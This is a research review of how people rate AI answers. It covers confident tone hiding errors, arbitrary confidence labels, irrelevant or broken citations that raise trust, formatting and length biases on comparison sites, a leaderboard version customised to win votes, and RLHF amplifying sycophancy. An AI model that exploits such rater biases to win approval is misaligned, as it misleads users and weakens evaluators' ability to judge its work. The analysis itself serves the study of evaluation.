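Raters can sometimes identify AI text even when it is unlabelled. Readers in Zhu's and Akpinar's studies did little or no better than chance, but in *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), which set out to find the upper limit of human ability, 19 annotators identified the source correctly 87.6% of the time across nine languages. Raters can also act on a wrong guess. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), most participants guessed which text in a pair involved AI, though without much confidence. They tended to prefer the AI-improved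 versions for clarity, but disagreed about which versions seemed trustworthy.

Researchers can ask raters to guess the source of a text, preferably after they have rated it, so that the question doesn't prompt them to look for clues while rating. A link between guesses and ratings is still hard to interpret. Akpinar's readers rated abstracts that they believed a person had written as clear and concise, but those qualities may have led them to guess that a person wrote the abstracts. Randomly assigned labels avoid this problem because a reader's opinion of a text cannot affect which label it gets.

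## Experiments that change the tone, layout or citations of AI answers

Researchers can swap a text's source label without changing the text. Tone is harder to vary on its own, because a model that rewrites its answer to sound more confident may also change what the answer claims. If the new version gets a higher rating, raters may have liked either the tone or the content. To tell which, researchers must keep the claims fixed or check how many are wrong.

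### Assertive and cautious answers

In a follow-up to their study of error marks and overall scores, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions to some requests and left others unchanged. They told the models either to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to be cautious, defensive and uncertain. Other instructions called for technical terms and long words, or for simple language suited to a child. Five models wrote 1,500 answers, and the raters saw only the requests and the answers.

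As before, separate groups of crowd workers scored overall quality and marked errors. A new third group rated how assertive and complex each answer was. Its ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, although answers in simple language also tended to be rated less assertive.

The instructions could also have changed how many errors the answers contained, so the researchers checked a sample of 300 answers for each type of error themselves. The table compares how often they and the crowd workers found factual errors, excluding answers in which the model refused the request.

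| Instruction to the model | Crowd workers found an error | Researchers found an error |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found nearly the most there. The workers underestimated the error rate by 22 percentage points for assertive answers and by 5 points for cautious ones. The same pattern appeared with answers that misrepresented information in the request. The workers missed many errors even though they had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google.

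Complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors the crowd workers marked, although technical additions had impressed non-experts in the older psychology experiments.

The researchers used their own marks as the standard and acknowledge that these were not strictly unbiased. The sample was also small. The 300 answers were divided among five kinds of instruction, about 60 for each, so the researchers' percentages correspond to about 14 faulty answers in the assertive group, 12 in the group with no instruction and six in the cautious group. With these numbers, chance could easily explain why the crowd's shortfall was larger for the assertive group than for the group with no instruction. The contrast between the assertive and cautious groups is less likely to be due to chance, but it rests on about 20 faulty answers. The models were again from 2023.

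Across the answers, overall quality scores correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues leave open whether raters rewarded confidence or whether good answers seemed more assertive because they were good.

The hidden instructions changed more than tone, so they can't show whether tone alone affected the ratings. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, and a refusal is both unassertive and unhelpful. Asked for a sloe gin recipe, one model with the cautious instruction replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin and explained how to make ordinary gin. A rater could mark that answer down for missing the point, whatever its tone. Cautious answers got the lowest quality scores, while the assertive instruction raised scores only slightly.

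### The same reasoning in a more confident tone

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers planted errors in some of a model's step-by-step explanations of its reasoning and changed the tone of the flawed and unflawed ones in the same way. Confident wording reduced the odds that participants would notice a flaw by about 39%, which would lower a 50% chance of noticing it to 38%. The effect was strongest when the explanation left something out.

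However, participants did not agree with the confident explanations more often or say they trusted them more. Trust ratings alone would therefore have shown no effect of tone. This fits Hosking's results, where tone also clearly affected error marks.

Explicit statements of certainty can have a much larger effect on whether people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be chance. Relying on these phrases is sensible only if they accurately reflect how likely the model is to be right.

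Text can also seem more credible after AI systems have rewritten it many times. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers passed scientific text about artificial sweeteners from one AI to another about a hundred times, then asked people to judge the first and last versions. Participants thought the last version had a more appropriate level of confidence, whether the original was hedged (4.74 against 3.72) or assertive (4.41 against 3.65). They also found it more credible, but were no more willing to use artificial sweeteners. This much rewriting can change a text's structure and content as well as its tone, so the higher ratings may have several causes.

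### Confidence labels and highlighting

An interface can also display a confidence rating beside an answer without changing the answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested several such displays on 5,151 American adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each participant spent at least 30 seconds looking at a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine.

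Half of the versions contained a wrong answer. One wrong answer was to water a snake plant every day and put it in direct sunlight, when the plant needs dry spells and indirect light. Another was that a two-kilogram block under a force of four newtons accelerates at 8 metres per second squared, which is the force multiplied by the mass. The correct answer is 2, the force divided by the mass.

Some participants saw only the answer. Others also saw source icons, a high or low confidence label, or a confidence figure of 85% or 30%. Another group saw source icons and an answer that included a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on the best care for a snake plant". The researchers varied the stated confidence independently of whether the answer was right.

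On a five-point scale, participants rated correct answers an average of 3.776 for accuracy and incorrect ones 3.628. The difference was 0.16 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen correct answer would be rated higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one only about 55% of the time. Among participants who saw a statement of confidence, the averages were 3.77 for high confidence and 3.62 for low. An arbitrary statement of confidence therefore affected the ratings about as much as whether the answer was right.

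High stated confidence also raised ratings of wrong answers about as much as ratings of right ones. Stated confidence did not indicate whether an answer was correct in this experiment, so its effect was bias, although a well-calibrated confidence figure could be worth using in a real product. The effect was small, at 0.15 points, and no display format received significantly higher accuracy ratings than the plain answer.

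When Warren and colleagues then told participants whether the answer was right, correctness changed their trust by almost two standard deviations, and the type of display no longer made a significant difference. This is consistent with people using such cues in place of knowledge they lack.

People interpret confidence figures differently. In interviews with eight AI users, some thought the figure was the probability that the answer was right, and others thought it was the proportion of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its answer, which would give a user little reason to check it again.

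In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 American adults answers collected from Google's AI search summaries. Some versions used orange highlighting to mark passages where the AI was supposedly unsure, and others added green highlighting for passages where it was confident. Both versions lowered trust, but orange alone lowered it more. Li and Aral conclude that stating the AI's confidence reduces trust whether that confidence is high or low. But no version had only green highlighting, so the experiment does not show how people would react to an answer marked as confident throughout.

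Marking uncertainty on small pieces of text may even make people more likely to accept an AI's answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants agreed with the AI more often when the display marked its uncertainty about individual tokens (words or parts of words), but they were no better at detecting its errors. A single uncertainty rating for the whole answer did not increase agreement, but it made people less confident in their own final answers. These results need not conflict with Li and Aral's, since people can report less trust in an answer and still accept it.

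### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their choice. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages that a search had found for the answer, while others saw citations to unrelated pages from earlier participants' questions.

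Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant.

The evidence on random citations is less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. In an analysis that adjusted for participants' backgrounds, valid citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones raised it by about 0.13. The increase from random citations could easily be due to chance.

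Even the difference between valid and random citations is hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants saw its web address only if they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 193 of the 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). For the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same. If finding an irrelevant address lowered a rating by a full point, the average would fall by only about 0.1. A bad citation could also have made people distrust later answers, but Ding and colleagues found no sign of this. Some of the difference probably came from the people in each group or the questions they asked.

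The statistical test makes such accidents look less likely than they are. Ding and colleagues assigned people to conditions, but their analysis of variance, which compared no citations, one and five, counted 3,040 separate answers. Ten ratings from one person are not ten independent pieces of evidence, because some people give high ratings to everything. A standard formula estimates how many independent ratings the data are worth:

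$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here N is the total number of ratings, m is the number per person, and ρ is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. If ρ were 0.3, the 3,040 ratings would be worth about 820 independent ones, and the reported test statistic of 10.23 would shrink to about 2.8, just short of the 3.0 needed for statistical significance. The true correlation could be lower, and citations may still have had an effect, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported probability of less than one in a thousand suggests.

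Participants who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. What they found may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they were already suspicious.

Li and Aral provide stronger evidence that references raise trust. They showed people the same search answers with or without reference links, and the links increased trust and willingness to share the answers. Broken or invented links worked as well as valid ones. The effect remained significant in a randomization test. It was larger among people without a college degree, and significant for only three of the nine search topics.

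The text was the same whether the links were valid or broken, so participants who saw broken links did not accept more false claims than those who saw valid ones. But they gave the answer credit for support that did not exist.

### Citations that help people spot errors

Real sources can make people's answers more accurate. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions and showed them answers from an imaginary assistant called Theta. The answers were right or wrong, and came with or without a paragraph of explanation and three clickable sources. All the sources were real and relevant, and tended to be accurate. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

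| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Participants agreed with Theta's bare answers more often when those answers were wrong, because Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered agreement with wrong ones from 78.2% to 68.2%. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both. If Theta were right half the time, participants would finish with the correct answer 44.5% of the time when they saw only its answer, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with sources and 51.5% with both.

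Ratings of how well Theta had justified its answer, on a seven-point scale, showed the same contrast. When Theta gave an explanation but no sources, participants rated right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 on average. When it gave sources but no explanation, the averages were 4.45 for right answers and 3.90 for wrong ones. Sources also raised the ratings of wrong answers, but by less than explanations did.

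Participants opened a source for about 28% of the answers that had sources but no explanation. This rate was higher than in Ding's experiment, perhaps because participants had to commit to an answer and had real pages to read. Forty-five wrote that they had overruled Theta when its answer conflicted with its sources, but 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because there were no sources, which is a reaction to the cue itself.

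Readers may respond to other visible support much as they do to citations. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people rated the accuracy of a chatbot's statements about data at 2.55 when it gave citations, 2.44 when it showed its code and 0.93 when it did neither. The difference between citations and code could be due to chance. Code can be good evidence for people who can read it, but it may also raise ratings from people who can't, much as Eriksson's irrelevant equation did.

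### Readable and faithful translations

If ease of reading makes a text seem better, people might prefer a smooth translation even when it leaves things out. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked 306 people to judge an English text that they believed a translation system had translated into Chinese and back. This setup let participants compare the result with the original without knowing Chinese.

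The researchers had actually prepared every text in advance. ChatGPT wrote an easy-to-read paraphrase of each original, and a researcher then made a more faithful version by restoring much of what the paraphrase had dropped. Some participants read simple stories, and others read long, difficult sentences from an English edition of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*.

For the simple stories, people rated the faithful version 0.58 points higher than the easy paraphrase on a seven-point scale. For the *Meditations*, the two versions scored almost the same, although the easy paraphrase had dropped much more of the original wording. Raters may have missed the lost content, or noticed it and thought the easier prose made up for it. They gave only one overall score, so Mao and colleagues cannot tell which.

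The study randomly assigned participants to the simple or the difficult text, but it tested the easy and faithful versions at different times. People recruited later might have expected more or less of AI translation. A general change in how generously people rated would probably have affected both texts, though, and the two versions' scores differed only for the simple one. The texts also differed in genre, period and length, so something other than difficulty could explain why their results differed.

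### Warmth, praise and emoji

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) tested whether a friendly tone makes an AI assistant more persuasive. They asked 407 people in Britain to consider a flood barrier for an imaginary city. Experts recommended setting money aside for its risks, and participants said whether they approved and how confident they were in the experts. Participants then talked to an assistant that argued against the experts, and answered both questions again.

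The assistant made the same arguments to every participant, but its style varied. A warm version praised the participant's questions and added emoji. Another version related its arguments to the participant's job, studies or hobbies. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

The plain assistant reduced confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and personal tailoring alone each weakened this effect by about 7 points on a 100-point scale. An assistant with both features was roughly as persuasive as the plain one. Neither feature made people trust the assistant more or clearly changed their decisions. In every version, more than half of those who had first approved the budget later rejected it.

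This is hard to reconcile with Chaiken's experiments, in which likable speakers were more persuasive when people had little at stake. Participants in this study also had little at stake, because the barrier was imaginary. Yazan and colleagues suggest that people might have thought the assistant was using praise to win them over, or seen emoji as a sign of incompetence, but did not test either idea. The plain assistant also scored above the midpoint for warmth, so there may have been little to gain from making it warmer.

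The separate effects of warmth and tailoring were no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the answers' length and readability. But warmth and tailoring had both changed length and readability, so the adjustment could have removed part of their effect. The experiment also measured persuasion, and someone may like a warm answer and rate it highly without changing their mind. The warm version combined emoji with greetings and praise, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of emoji.

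### Bold text and lists

Few randomised experiments with human raters seem to have changed only the bold text, lists or emoji in a chatbot's answer, even though these features are common and easy to add or remove.

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) gives examples in which GPT-4, acting as a judge, reversed its preference between two answers after the losing one gained bold text or a list. The wording did not explain the reversals, but a language model may react to formatting differently from a person. Zilinskas and colleagues found that answers with more bold text won public votes more often, but better answers may also contain more bold text.

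An experiment could show raters the same answers with and without formatting, and ask one group which version they prefer and another which is more likely to be accurate. Comparing the two groups would show whether raters just like the formatting or mistakenly take it as a sign of accuracy. The answers should include planted errors, some in bold and some not, because bold text might make an error more convincing or just easier to notice.

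If formatting raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 54%, the experiment would need more than 1,000 independent votes to be likely to detect the effect. The French votes would suggest an effect of about that size for a moderate increase in bold text. A public comparison site could run the experiment by removing the formatting from a random half of its answers before visitors vote, and it could easily collect enough votes.

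## What votes on public comparison sites show

Until someone runs that experiment, most of the evidence on bold text and lists has to come from votes already cast on public comparison sites. These sites have collected far more votes than most experiments could afford to, mostly on questions the voters chose themselves, but the formatting was not assigned at random.

### How style adjustment works

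LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, describes a way to separate a model's strength from its presentation. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts a vote only from the strengths of the two competing models. LMSYS's version also uses the length of each answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

The first step is to work out how much the two answers differ on each feature f, relative to their total:

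$$d_f = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Because of the division, 20 extra tokens count for a lot between short answers and for little between long ones. An answer of 40 tokens against one of 20 gives a difference of 0.33, while 520 against 500 gives 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation, roughly a typical difference between two answers. Write z for the rescaled difference. The probability that model A's answer wins becomes

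$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f z_f)}}$$

Each γ is a style coefficient, which shows how strongly a feature is associated with winning. A computer finds the strengths and style coefficients that together best fit all the votes.

The coefficient for length was 0.249, so an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 ≈ 1.28). If the two models were equally strong, the longer answer would win about 56% of the time, equivalent to a 43-point lead on the chess-style rating scale.

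Suppose model A's answers are usually about one standard deviation longer than model B's, and A wins 60% of their contests. The ordinary method puts A about 70 points ahead. Style adjustment attributes 43 of those points to length, leaving A 27 points ahead, enough to win about 54% of contests between answers of equal length. The adjustment works only because the difference in length varies from one contest to the next. If it were always the same, votes between these two models could not be used to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

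The coefficients for formatting were much smaller than the one for length, but they grew when LMSYS left length out of the formula.

| Feature | All four features | Formatting only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | not included |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so when the formula has no term for length, the coefficient for lists reflects part of the effect of length. A style coefficient therefore depends on which other features the formula includes.

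After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS warned that the adjustment might also remove real differences in quality from the ranking, since a model that explains its reasoning step by step writes a longer answer and may also write a better one. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials to settle such questions.

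### Tone and emoji

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) extended the method to emoji and tone. A Gemini model labeled the tone of each chatbot's replies on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

Length still had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headers, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold text. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.043 for a negative tone. Emoji made almost no difference when the other features were equal, with a coefficient of −0.004.

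Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These raw win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers, so they may be high partly because stronger models tended to write more cheerfully. However, very negative answers beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some visitors had typed requests such as "Roast me" and wanted an insult.

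### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

Meta released its model Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and promoted its high position on the site, by then called LMArena. But voters had seen a different version from the one the public could download. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests involving the version voters saw. In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) posted, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that that version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

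In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) measured how the two versions differed. They gave the public version the same prompts as the LMArena version and had a Gemini model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait. Their score for a trait is the share of pairs in which the LMArena version showed more of it, minus the share in which the public version did. The score for wordiness was 0.97, so the LMArena version was wordier in at least 97% of pairs. The scores for bold and italic text and for enthusiasm were 0.96 and 0.95.

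According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version ranked second without style adjustment and fifth with it. The ordinary version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

Style may not account for the whole 30-place gap, because the two versions may also have differed in the content of their answers. Scores on the site were close together, so a modest difference could move a model many places. Style adjustment lowered the customised version by only three places, which leaves most of the gap unexplained. Some of it may come from features outside the formula, such as enthusiasm. The coefficients, which are averages over many models, may also be too small for a model with such an extreme style.

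Companies can also gain from testing many versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* criticises undisclosed private testing on the site combined with selective reporting of the scores. If a company tests ten equally good versions and luck spreads their scores with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. If the versions differ in style, the company is also likely to pick the one whose style voters like most.

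### Arena's current rules

The site is now called Arena. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer that wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it until it can be retested. Arena also marks scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

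Developers may still test several versions in private. New votes after release should correct for a lucky score, but they don't remove the advantage of a style that voters like, because the released model has the same style.

Arena's leaderboard has shown style-adjusted rankings by default since May 2025, according to Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *RSI Arena*. In August 2025, however, Arena returned its leaderboard for chatbots with web search to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model because style seemed to have different effects there (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*).

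In May 2026 Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into ordinary chats, and found two new biases in them. Voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model that had written the earlier replies. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to the formula, much as it does for style. Removing the effect of position is easier to justify than removing the effects of length and formatting, because an answer's position on the screen is unrelated to its quality.

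### French votes on 116 models

Zilinskas and colleagues applied a similar method to 137,113 votes on 116 models from the French site Compar:IA. They first adjusted only for formatting, then added length and several measures of language. The table shows how much the odds of winning rose with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

| Feature | Formatting only | Length and language added |
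|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +6.6% | +1.7% |
| Emoji | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +0.8% | +2.4% |
| Length | not included | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | not included | +16.8% |

In an even contest the odds are 1 to 1. An increase of 19% makes them 1.19 to 1, so the probability of winning is 1.19/2.19, or 54.3%. The equivalent in rating points is

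$$400 \times \log_{10} 1.19 \approx 30$$

An 11% increase in the odds raises an even chance to 52.6%, or by about 18 rating points. The second column uses 127,092 votes because some votes lacked the language measurements. The missing votes do not explain the fall, because the figure for bold text in the smaller set was 20.4% before the researchers added length and language.

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words in a moving 50-word window. It was almost unrelated to answer length here, and a voter can notice it only by reading. Higher variety may reflect richer prose, or just more technical terms and less repetition.

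With all the features included, 36 of the 116 models moved by ten or more ranks. The heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The added features only slightly improved the accuracy of predicting individual votes, from 63.5% with the formatting model to 64.2% with the full model. Ranks can still shift this much because a small advantage that recurs across many votes can move a model past many closely ranked models.

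Bold text mattered less in longer conversations. In the full analysis, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after one exchange, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after two or more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell much less, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Voters may rely less on appearance when they have seen more of what each model can do. But voters chose whether to continue, and those who did may have had different questions or read more carefully from the start.

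The link between bold text and votes also varied by subject. When the formula included only formatting, bold text was associated with 64% higher odds of winning for questions about politics and 15% higher odds for questions about education. The subject groups were much smaller than the full set, so their exact order is uncertain. Bold text was associated with lower odds for translations, where emphasis has little purpose, but that result could be due to chance.

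The data do not identify voters, so one person may have cast many of the votes, and the true uncertainty may be larger than the reported margins.

### Supporting and irrelevant citations

Search Arena was a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web. Over seven weeks in 2025, people cast more than 12,000 votes there on 13 models. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Search Arena* that answers with more citations won more often, with a coefficient of 0.209.

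The researchers then checked whether the citations supported the claims beside them. A language model split each answer into claims, compared each claim with the page it cited, and marked the page as supporting, irrelevant or contradictory. The coefficient was 0.285 for the number of supporting citations and 0.273 for the number of irrelevant ones. If these coefficients are read the same way as LMSYS's, each corresponds to winning about 57% of otherwise even contests. Contradictory citations had no significant effect.

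Miroyan and colleagues conclude that voters do not distinguish between supporting and irrelevant citations. The near-identical figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because the check covered only about 800 conversations. With 800 votes, the margin of error would be around ±0.14 on each coefficient and ±0.2 on the difference between them. Voters could therefore value supporting citations a good deal more than irrelevant ones, or somewhat less.

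Some of the irrelevant citations led to loosely related pages, and others to pages whose content differed slightly from the claim. To notice the problem, voters would have had to open and read the pages, which participants in Ding's citation experiment rarely did. Answers with more claims also have room for more citations, both relevant and irrelevant, so voters may have been rewarding coverage.

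Answers that cited technical sites, blogs and social media won slightly more often than others with the same number of citations, while answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly less often. Miroyan and colleagues read some of the losing answers and found that the Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question or not current enough. In one case, the question was about sports news and the preferred answer cited a news outlet. Preferring the more current source there seems sensible.

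### Different sites, different preferences

Votes on other sites show different formatting preferences. Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot, then asked people at a research conference and online to compare the chatbots in two rounds. The researchers fitted the same four style features as LMSYS.

| Feature | Chatbot Arena, 2024 | RSI Arena, first round | RSI Arena, second round |
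|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

In the first round, one standard deviation more bold text raised the odds of winning by about 25%, compared with 2% on Chatbot Arena. In the second round, the effect disappeared. Chance could explain why, since the rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, but the agents had also retrained the chatbots between rounds.

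In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long.

Length mattered more than formatting on Chatbot Arena, whereas bold text had a larger coefficient than length in the French data. Part of this contrast may come from how the differences between answers were calculated, since Zilinskas and colleagues used the plain difference and LMSYS used the relative difference. The voters, languages and models also differed. A coefficient from one site is therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could gain from bold text on another.

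Verified users, like anonymous visitors, prefer longer answers. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a rival site with verified users, 89% of whom have a college degree. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer, and 20% when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that people may take the wait as a sign of careful thought, but says that something it did not measure could also explain the result.

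Findeis and colleagues compared expert and non-expert raters on 10,000 pairs of answers that both groups had judged. They used the same kind of score as before, this time to measure how often raters' choices matched a trait. Wordiness scored 0.30 to 0.32 among experts, 0.37 among non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo as a judge. Bold and italic text scored about 0.16 in both human groups. Expertise seems to weaken the preference for length a little and the preference for formatting hardly at all.

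### Bias or completeness?

Adjusting for style corrects an error if presentation misleads voters, but not if they choose long, well-organised answers because those are more complete. Two patterns suggest that voters look for completeness. In the French data, extra length went with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% among longer ones. Voters who wanted a complete answer would behave this way, because more text adds less once an answer has covered the question. In Search Arena, the coefficient for length was 0.156 on simple factual questions and 0.334 overall, so voters cared less about length when a short answer was enough. Voters who always picked the longer answer would not produce either pattern.

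Zilinskas and colleagues also compared the French rankings with benchmarks, tests that do not depend on voters' preferences. Adjusting for presentation did not clearly bring the ranking closer to the test results, as it might have if presentation mainly misled voters. Across 38 models, the raw ranking had a correlation of 0.717 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of ability. The correlation fell to 0.703 after adjustment for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

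Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each difference could be due to chance. In Huang and colleagues' first round, which covered only ten models, the correlation between ratings and benchmark progress barely changed, from 0.73 before adjustment to 0.72 after.

Some individual ranking changes look more convincing. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, style adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Anyone who already thought GPT-5.3 was the stronger model will find the adjusted ranking more believable, but that belief is not independent evidence that the adjustment is correct. Neither model was among the 38 in the main comparison.

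The benchmark results do not show that voters were right to favour formatting. Newer models may be both more capable and more heavily formatted, so the raw ranking could agree well with benchmarks even if formatting added nothing to an answer. Benchmarks also mostly check whether an answer is correct, while voters may care how well it explains something.

The voting data also don't include which answers were right, so researchers can't use them alone for the lens model's test for bias. The coefficients don't show how adding bold text to an existing answer would affect the votes. More votes of the same kind would make the coefficients more precise but wouldn't solve either problem.

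Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that sites publish the raw and adjusted rankings side by side. A large gap between a model's two positions shows that its rank depends heavily on presentation, but not which position is fairer.

### Surge AI's criticism and the case for Arena

Surge AI thinks no adjustment can fix the problem. The company sells human ratings and training data to AI developers, so it would benefit if they stopped trusting free public votes. It reviewed 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors skim for two seconds and then favor length, bold headers and emoji.

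In one of Surge's examples, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular pan 117, so a cook who followed that answer could end up with far too much batter. The vote is hard to defend as a matter of preference, because anyone who asks about pan sizes presumably wants to know whether the recipe will fit. But Surge chose the example to make its point, and one chosen example doesn't show how common such votes are.

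The figure of 52% is hard to interpret because careful judges also disagree. In a check of 100 Search Arena votes, experts agreed with the voters 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A reviewer who did not write the prompt may also misjudge what the voter wanted.

Other evidence casts doubt on the claim that voters barely read the answers. Huang and colleagues included some contests where one answer was off-topic, and voters passed 100 of these 102 checks. Those voters were a smaller and perhaps more careful group than Arena's, and an off-topic answer is much easier to spot than a false one. The coefficient for emoji on the site itself was close to zero. Since September 2025, Arena has also removed votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns, but this does not remove the votes of ordinary visitors who believe a false answer.

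The argument for Arena is that preference is worth measuring for its own sake. LMSYS wrote that, for human preference, "it's not just what you say, but how you say it". Miroyan and colleagues add that only the person who wrote a prompt knows what they wanted. Only 19% of the prompts in Search Arena asked for a simple fact, and most of the others asked for work such as analysis, recommendations or creative writing, where an outside expert's preference is not clearly more correct than the user's.

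Arena also has a commercial interest. It sells AI developers and other businesses detailed evaluations based on its users' activity, and its annualised revenue had reached $100 million by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

The French ranking still had a correlation of 0.70 with the Epoch index after adjustment for formatting, which would be unlikely if voters responded only to formatting. Surge is right, however, that a vote is not a fact-check. The correlation is measured across models, and a site can rank models fairly well even if many individual votes go to wrong answers. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of votes, but a shared preference for confident or well-formatted errors would raise the rankings of the models that make the most of them.

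## What happens when models are trained on ratings

Training on ratings can turn a preference that is barely visible in them, such as a liking for bold text, into a strong tendency in the finished model. Developers build a reward model from the ratings, adjust the language model to earn higher scores, and often collect more ratings on its new answers. The same preference may put the wrong model first in a public ranking, but the ranking doesn't change the models' answers.

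### How a small preference grows

Suppose raters choose the answer with bold text 55% of the time when two answers are otherwise equally good. In the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a gap in strength of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, so an accurate reward model would give bold text a bonus of about 0.2 points.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what training does with such a bonus. In an idealised version of training, the probability of each possible answer depends on its reward r:

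$$\text{new probability} \propto \text{old probability} \times e^{kr}$$

Here k is how strongly the training favours high rewards over staying close to the original model. If bold and plain answers earn the same rewards apart from the bonus, then

$$\text{new odds of bold text} = \text{old odds} \times e^{0.2k}$$

Suppose raters prefer answers with bold text 55 to 45, and the model originally used bold text in 20% of its answers. With k = 10, the setting for some of the training runs in *From Lists to Emojis*, the share rises to 65%. With k = 20, it rises to 93%.

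Developers can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Suppose the model writes eight equally good answers, each with a 20% chance of containing bold text. At least one will contain it 83% of the time, and any reward bonus for bold text, however small, is enough for such an answer to be chosen.

Collecting more votes does not average out a tendency that raters share, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. They suspect that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, though they have no data on this yet.

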